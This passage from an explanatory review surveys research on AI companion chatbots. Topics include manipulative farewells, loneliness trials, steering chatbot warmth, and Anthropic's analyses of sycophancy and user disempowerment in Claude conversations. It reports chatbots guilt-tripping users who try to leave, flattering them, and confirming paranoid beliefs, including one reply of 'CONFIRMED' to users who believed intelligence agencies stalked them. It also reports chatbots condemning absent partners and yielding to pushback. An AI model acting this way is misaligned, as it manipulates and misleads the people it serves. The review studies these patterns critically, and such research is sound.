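Openly needy or controlling replies made people want to quit. Replies that hinted at one more thing kept people longest and didn't increase their intention to quit. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. His own results are less clear, because participants who read the exchange rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research, adds that curiosity has less effect on people when they suspect a manipulative motive.

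In these farewells, the chatbot resists the user's decision to leave by claiming to have feelings or promising to reveal a secret. This doesn't fit the pattern in the advice experiments, because the chatbot isn't agreeing with the user. It is closer to relationship-seeking, which a month-long trial has tested over a more realistic period.

### Whether the apps learned this from feedback

Feedback could reward such replies. Chai's main label from 2023 counted a reply as a success if the user sent at least two more messages, and replies that hinted at one more thing drew an average of 3.6 more messages. A company that measured retention instead might eliminate the needy and controlling replies, but probably not the hint, since it didn't make people want to quit.

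Finding a tactic in an app doesn't show that feedback caused it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it comes from optimisation, the developer's instructions or a side effect of other training. The tactic could also come from how the characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive boyfriend character who grabs the user's arm may be following its creator's description. Language models also learn from fiction, in which people often beg each other to stay.

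Comparing the apps doesn't show whether training for engagement causes manipulative farewells. Talkie's owner, MiniMax, trains on how long people stay, and 57% of Talkie's farewells were manipulative. But Chai, which had published its method for rewarding continued conversation, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Either company may have changed its methods before the test, and six apps are too few to separate the effect of training from the effects of their other differences.

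## Trials of loneliness, mood and attachment

Lonely people may feel better after using a companion app, and a chatbot that learns from their ratings would then be learning to comfort people. How good this is for users depends on how long the comfort lasts and what other effects the chatbot has. Since 2024, researchers have run trials that randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to none, for up to six weeks.

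### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of benefit. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot believing it was a person. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale immediately before and after.

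| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 7.1 with the stranger, so De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the two were about equally effective. But with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. The researchers also tested each group's change separately, which doesn't show that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did. They excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people.

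In a larger experiment, 1,381 people talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and an assistant instructed to be formal and impersonal lowered it by 2.1. The third, which could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, made no difference.

Participants also rated how heard they felt, that is, whether the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with attention and empathy. The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers changed the chatbot's whole manner at once, and people rated everything after the same chat, so someone whose mood had lifted for another reason might have given better answers to all the questions.

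Asking about loneliness before the chat could have prompted people to report relief afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 713 people and asked only at the end. The companion group still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than the group with the limited chatbot.

Their longest experiment lasted a week. Each day, 314 people completed a 15-minute chat, while a control group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a chat, and scores after a chat were about 5.5 points lower than the control group's.

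The relief returned every day, but there is little sign that it accumulated. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among chatbot users. They averaged 36.6 points before their daily chats, while the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The daily relief is still worth something, but by the next day chatbot users seem to have been about as lonely as the control group.

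### Setting a chatbot's warmth with a number

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how warm a chatbot was and followed people for a month. They wanted to control relationship-seeking, which in their trial included joking, claiming emotions and lived experience, disclosing more over time and showing personal investment in the user.

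They did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length. The researchers added it to the activations a at one layer in the middle of the model, so that the next layer received

a + λv

instead of a. The multiplier λ works like a dial. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, at λ = 1 it is strongly relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal.

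To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

Kirk and colleagues chose a steering vector over written instructions because a participant might undo the instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When they simulated such requests, models with written instructions moved about four points away from their assigned style on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models moved less than a quarter of a point.

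Turning up the warmth dial also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but the warmer versions probably still agreed with people more. Some of the effects on users may therefore come from agreement rather than warmth.

### A month of conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

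The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions (positive λ) with those who had relationship-avoiding ones (negative λ). All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| Chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
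| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement ratings shrank over the month, from 11 points after the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Just under half of this drop came from people getting bored with these versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people getting used to the cold versions, which didn't try to be their friend and whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

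By contrast, sadness at parting, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose in every group by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with more relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The sense of being understood declined, also faster with more relationship-seeking versions. But the decline was modest enough that, at the reported rates, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot would still have felt about nine points more understood in the last week than people with a relationship-avoiding one.

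The researchers also measured attachment by what people did. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single conversation. But relationship-seeking versions didn't receive significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards.

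### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and felt less attached to it. Its replies were still coherent, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that claims of lived experience and heavy displays of emotion from a machine put people off.

They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The average rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the level with the strongest effects. This trend is consistent with training on user preferences making chatbots warmer, but the analysis didn't test the cause, and developers also choose a chatbot's personality deliberately. The peak suggests that if a company optimises for what users like, users' ratings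 would discourage extreme warmth but encourage the moderate warmth that creates the most attachment.

### Health and memory

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking made no measurable difference to either score. The estimated effects were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, with margins of error that exclude any difference above about a tenth of a standard deviation. Mood improved slightly more during conversations with the warmer versions, by 2.5 points on average, but this advantage also shrank.

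Both groups in that comparison had a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of conversation is better than none. Kirk and colleagues tried to find out by comparing the main trial with the study of single conversations. People who discussed politics for a month ended it in better emotional health than people who had talked to the chatbot once, but people who discussed personal matters did not. The researchers infer that the personal conversations weren't harmful but may have taken up time that people could have used better. This inference is weak because they hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies. The randomised comparison provides stronger evidence that emotional health was lower after a month of personal conversations than after a month of political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

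Memory had surprisingly little effect, although participants clearly noticed it. They rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Memory changed neither their health nor how much they liked the chatbot. It slightly shifted their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend (3.0 points) and made AI in general seem more conscious to them (4.5 points). Warmth shifted both ratings much more, by 14.5 and 11.0 points. It also made people credit the chatbot with remembering them when it had no memory.

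*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory again with 992 people, who discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another received a profile from a questionnaire, and a third received neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated conversations than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect what people disclosed and how they responded to advice. A month is also a short time to test memory, since its main attraction may be that the chatbot remembers events such as a divorce two years later.

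### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may keep wanting a drug they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in each participant. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by sadness at parting from it.

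Over the month, liking the chatbot and wanting it both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, and the researchers describe this group as showing signals of dependency.

To measure how much relationship-seeking contributed, they used the "number needed to harm", a figure from epidemiology. It is

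1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure),

or the number of people who must be exposed for one more of them to be affected. The figure was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones. For people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, it was 11. Together with the odds ratios that the researchers report, these figures imply that the pattern rose from about 21% to 25% of people in the first comparison and from about 18% to 27% in the second.

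The word "dependency" is hard to justify here. The only measure of wanting is one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which participants rated four times. Sadness at parting is a sign of attachment, but the statement doesn't measure whether people needed the chatbot.

The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while their liking slipped from 80 to 79 would count as showing signs of dependency. Sadness jumped in the final week because the conversations were ending, which would push many people into that category. Nearly one in five people who spent a month debating UK policy with a deliberately cold chatbot met the criteria, though they seem unlikely to have been dependent on it.

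The statistical evidence is also uneven. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an increase but not a decrease. With a conventional two-sided test, the result behind the figure of 23 would be at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), while the result for relationship-seeking and personal conversation together would be clearly significant. "Wanting without liking" fairly describes their finding if "wanting" means feeling a little sadder each week. The trial is a reason to measure dependence directly, by asking about lost sleep, neglected friends or distress during an outage.

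### What first-session ratings miss

Developers usually collect preferences after a single reply or conversation, when relationship-seeking appeals most. A company that compared Kirk and colleagues' versions after one session would see an 11-point engagement advantage for relationship-seeking. A month later, the same people would report an advantage of only 4 points, so a company that trained on the first result would overvalue warmth.

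Collecting ratings later would reduce the reward for warmth but not reverse it, since the relationship-seeking versions were still rated higher after 20 sessions. Using return visits as feedback might not correct the problem either, because relationship-seeking versions also led to more sadness at parting and a stronger wish for AI companionship. Both could bring people back even when they enjoyed the conversations less. The trial couldn't test this because participants were paid to return.

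What a company asks users to rate may matter as much as when it asks. People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful, and the gap in helpfulness ratings barely changed over the month. A company that asked specifically whether a reply had helped might therefore train its model less strongly to act like a friend.

### Heavier use and worse outcomes

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial of similar length with ChatGPT itself. They asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three forms of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). The trial was part of a project with OpenAI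 that also included a separate analysis of ChatGPT use.

Unlike the study by Kirk and colleagues, this trial used a scale for emotional dependence that covers both distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. After the first week, the average score was only 1.45, on a range from 1 to 5. Participants also reported how lonely they were, how much time they spent with other people, and any problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of life.

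The assigned conditions made small differences. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The advantages of voice faded among heavier users.

Adjusting for time makes the comparison of voice and text less reliable than a randomised result normally is, because it matches different kinds of people. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed. Since the voice itself affected how long people talked, six minutes was typical for someone who spoke, but someone who typed for that long may have been an unusually keen user.

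The most quoted result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and had more problematic use. But the trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT did them no harm. Loneliness and heavy use could also each increase the other. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to assign people to different amounts of use.

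Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. These trends are hard to interpret because every participant had a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could account for both.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whom the same 981 people preferred to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal. This shift is a more specific warning sign than minutes of use because it concerns whom people would turn to with their next problem.

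### Why short and long trials disagree

De Freitas and colleagues found clear relief from loneliness, while Kirk and colleagues found no gain in health from a warmer chatbot. The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things, and a chatbot could cheer someone up every evening without giving them more human company. De Freitas's team asked how lonely people felt a few minutes after a kind conversation. Kirk's team compared a warm chatbot with a cold one and asked about people's lives in general after a month.

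The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting another new student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling. After the two weeks, though, Sam had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had. Only students who texted a person were less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

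Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so feeling heard may be enough for relief but not for lasting change. Students showed Sam less empathy in return, and Li suspects that people also need the chance to care for someone else. A fellow student can also offer practical things, such as an invitation to a party. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details to stay in touch.

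The comparison somewhat favored the human partners, because the pairs had met briefly in person before they began to text. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start, so the chatbot had less loneliness to reduce, and they had many other people to meet on campus. The researchers say that a companion chatbot might do more for an isolated older person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial with 183 people over 21 days, also found no overall effect on loneliness.

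Trials may also understate the benefit because they give chatbots to people who didn't ask for one. Shi and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then assigned them one or the other at random. After five minutes of conversation, people rated AI support above human support only if they had originally chosen AI. People who download a companion app mostly want one, so they may get more from it than the average trial participant.

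In the same experiments, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even when they had wanted a person. A bad match may therefore persist. None of these trials can show whether such preferences grow stronger over years. Surveys cover longer periods but can't randomly assign people to have a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, followed up with Character.AI users after one year.

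### Three weeks of agreement

Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot was probably also more agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of agreement by giving each chatbot the same instructions about tone. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot discussed 12 personal dilemmas, many of which involved a questionable plan such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

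People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one, and the difference grew with each conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the sense of being understood declined. Agreement may keep its effect longer than displays of friendship, although the two trials also used different models and questions.

At the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were a little less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in wellbeing or in time spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends seem disappointing by comparison. The satisfaction measure was exploratory and the difference is small, so the result should be replicated by another team before anyone relies on it.

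In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best rather than that its advice was more useful. A company that learned from such choices would select the sycophantic chatbot, which had left people slightly less content with their friends over three weeks.

### An app that sends people to each other

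The trial with the clearest lasting benefit tested Flourish, the wellness app that had no manipulative farewells in De Freitas's tests. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *AI for Proactive Mental Health*) gave the app to about half of 486 students at three US colleges for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks briefly about how the user feels and then suggests something to do, often with another person, such as complimenting someone.

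Students with the app reported more positive emotions than the control group, with a difference of 0.33 standard deviations in week six. Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging grew, though both effects were small. The app made no significant difference to depression, anxiety, stress or negative emotions. The students were mostly healthy and used the app lightly, which limited the possible clinical effect.

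A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people who receive an app know that researchers hope it will help. The trial also can't separate the effects of the chatbot's sympathy from those of the activities it suggested. Two of the researchers work for Flourish and sit on its board, and De Freitas, another co-author, advises the company and owns shares in it. An independent team could test whether the suggestions to contact others help by comparing the same chatbot with and without them.

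### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and reported more social support. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General wellbeing and emotional state didn't change.

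The participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to do them good. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% compared with 14%), and only 442 people answered the later survey. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would have found it hardest. Usage records showed that the groups' use of AI did not differ significantly in the weeks after the break, so the reason for the lasting effect is unclear.

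Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. Only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 84% of participants said they used it most often for productivity. When they couldn't use it, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. If this explains why loneliness fell, a chatbot with no warmth can still leave people slightly lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked other people.

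## What conversation records and ratings show

People in trials talk to a chatbot because researchers ask them to. Records of ordinary use show what people choose to talk about and how the chatbot replies, but not how those people are doing a month later. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the general assistant Claude, have both published large analyses of such records. One of Anthropic's studies also compares what happened in conversations with users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which helps show what a chatbot might learn from that feedback.

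### Conversations about feelings

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a model to sort about 4.5 million conversations. In 2.9% of them, people came for emotional or psychological reasons, such as wanting relationship advice, coaching, counselling or companionship. Companionship and role-play combined made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations.

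The researchers also had a model score the tone of people's messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). In conversations with at least six messages from the user, the last three were slightly more positive on average than the first three. This is consistent with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured after 15 minutes with a chatbot, and it comes from people who had chosen to use Claude.

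This result is weaker evidence than a trial, though. People tend to open with the problem and then discuss solutions in more neutral language, so the score could rise even if they feel no better. The comparison also leaves out anyone who gave up after three messages. Anthropic takes the result as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns, but a person's mood can also improve because Claude agrees with them. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of these supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice.

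Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups ran their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. In early results from a laboratory at the University of Oxford, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may have been a response to users who were already cheerful. Either way, a company that scored replies by how users reacted would rate warm replies high and disagreement low.

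### Three kinds of distortion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of raters' preference for agreement.) They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes, whether or not it did.

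Reality distortion potential concerns facts. In one of the researchers' examples, a user suspects a neighbour of spying through a smart TV because the TV clicks and flickers. The chatbot calls this "absolutely possible" and recommends unplugging it.

There is potential for value judgement distortion when someone lets the chatbot decide a moral question for them. Some users repeatedly asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and the users accepted its judgement.

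Action distortion potential arises when the chatbot takes over decisions or words that should express a person's own values. Some users had Claude write every message to someone they were courting, including the emojis, and Claude told the users to wait three or four hours before replying.

None of these has to end badly. Many people would welcome help with a difficult message, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. Users also asked for most of this. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the study that people sought verdicts and scripts, and that Claude provided them when it could have turned the question back to the user. Flattering agreement, rather than invented facts, was the most common source of reality distortion potential. In the worst cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them.

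### How far to trust the classifiers

To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: attachment, reliance and dependency, vulnerability, and a tendency to treat the chatbot as an authority.

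To check these ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is an easy standard to meet, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The researchers also deliberately filled this sample with apparently severe cases. This helps test whether the model recognises such cases, but provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary use, where severe cases are very rare. If Opus wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it labelled as severe reality distortion. The screening also missed some cases. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe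 for distortion.

### How common the patterns were

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary.

| What Opus rated | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
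| Attachment | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, though the chart in Anthropic's summary shows a rate closer to 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

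The 8% is about a hundred times the 0.076%, but the two figures don't conflict, because the larger one covers only personal topics, counts all three kinds of distortion and includes moderate cases. A moderate rating for action distortion potential can mean that someone kept asking what they should do about an important decision, which is a fairly ordinary question for an adviser, so the 8% is not the share of people harmed.

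Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Some of these people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs. In another 0.018%, users had apparently acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and they later regretted. The researchers think the true rates are higher, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

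### Attachment and dependence

The more attached or dependent a user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have disempowerment potential. Among conversations with that potential, attachment and treating the chatbot as an authority were the factors most strongly associated with signs that the potential had been realised.

Part of this pattern may arise because Opus judged everything from the same transcript and some of the definitions overlap. For example, a user who asks "what should I do" before every small decision scores on both action distortion and dependence. The link with attachment is more informative, because telling a chatbot "I love you" isn't in itself a sign of false beliefs or delegated decisions.

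Even so, the link doesn't show that attachment makes people easier to mislead, because a crisis could lead someone both to grow attached to a chatbot and to want it to make decisions for them. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. Most of the rest involved people who had some human support but felt it left gaps.

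### What users gave a thumbs-up

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The positive share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, across all three kinds of distortion.

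Where the potential had apparently been realised, ratings fell well below the baseline when users had acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above it when users had adopted a false belief. If Claude wrongly persuades someone that a colleague is plotting against them, that person may feel grateful for the warning, so developers can't rely on a thumbs-down to catch this kind of mistake.

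The low ratings after people acted are less revealing because the classifier recognised distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who say they regret following a chatbot's advice will naturally rate it badly. Anyone who sent Claude's draft and was pleased with the result wouldn't appear in this group, so the finding doesn't show that people usually regret taking Claude's advice. The result for value judgements is weaker still because the researchers had no confirmed example to test that classifier on.

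The main comparison also has several limitations. People choose whether to leave a rating, and they may do so mostly when a conversation goes very well or very badly. The researchers matched each rating to the whole conversation, so they can't tell which reply prompted it. Users also didn't see an alternative, so someone who spent an hour discussing a painful break-up might also have given a franker Claude a thumbs-up.

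Timing could also raise the approval rate of flagged conversations. Positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users were rating everything more highly. If all of them dated from June to October 2025, timing alone would put their approval rate at about 83%, three points above the overall baseline. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different topics, which rules out the simplest explanation, that people are harsher about faulty code than about advice. Ruling out timing would require a comparison within each month.

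Even with those reservations, the ratings show no sign that users notice and dislike these patterns until someone regrets what they did. This is evidence against the idea that thumbs-downs would tend to train the patterns away.

### What a reward model made of such replies

Companies don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they tended to draw disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Opus judged which replies were disempowering.

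The researchers then used the reward model to score increasingly large sets of candidate replies and picked the highest-scoring reply from each set. If the reward model discouraged disempowering replies, their share among the picked replies should have fallen as the sets grew. The share did not change substantially. In terms of Shapira and colleagues' formula for agreement, m₁ and m₀ were roughly equal, so training on this score would leave disempowering replies about as common as before.

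The reward model showed no strong preference for disempowering replies, which is better than the thumbs data might suggest. But if some other part of training made Claude more inclined to issue verdicts, this reward model wouldn't reliably correct it.

Some of the examples also raise doubts about what the test measured. In one, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't think straight and begs the chatbot to decide what to do. One reply tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. Opus classed the firmer reply as disempowering, and the reward model scored it higher, at 0.838 compared with −0.139. If those scores follow the standard formula for comparisons, about 73% of people would choose the firmer reply.

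They would have a good case, because the user had asked for a decision about lunch and got one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that Opus sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one of them included a phrase such as "you know best". Training with a reward model that learned to prefer such phrases would make the wording more deferential without necessarily leaving anyone freer to decide. The test would be more useful if it concentrated on replies that confirm a delusion or condemn an absent partner, because those differ from the alternatives in substance.

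### Agreement under pressure

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, users sought personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to approach someone they liked. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

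Users also disputed Claude's answers most often when the subject was relationships, and sycophancy was twice as common when they did (18% compared with 9%). So people can get the answer they want by arguing, without any change to the model. If they then rate the conversation, they may give a thumbs-up to the reply in which Claude gave way.

Anthropic used rated conversations to test new versions of Claude for sycophancy. It found ones in which older versions had been sycophantic, gave the new versions the first part as though the earlier replies were their own, and checked how they continued. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained the newer model on artificial relationship dilemmas modelled on the ways users push back, but it had also changed other things, so the dilemmas may not account for all of the improvement.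 The thumbs buttons were used to find difficult cases, so Anthropic didn't have to assume that a thumbs-up meant a good answer.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

OpenAI's records suggest that emotional use is concentrated in a small group. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study to the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. The analysis used 25 automatic classifiers to detect, for example, whether the user sought support or ChatGPT used a pet name such as "sweetie".

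OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with its heaviest users, meaning anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of messages on at least one day of the study. Signs of emotion were more common among the heavy users, but even most of their conversations were fairly neutral or practical. A small subset accounted for much of the emotional use. People in this subset were significantly more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

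Such a small group may not show up in averages. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users and the random sample gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of each group thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

The study also shows that patterns in ordinary use can be misleading about causes. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text users showed more emotional cues per message. People who want to talk about their feelings may be more likely to choose voice, which could explain the difference in ordinary use even if talking aloud doesn't draw feelings out.

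### How small rates become large numbers

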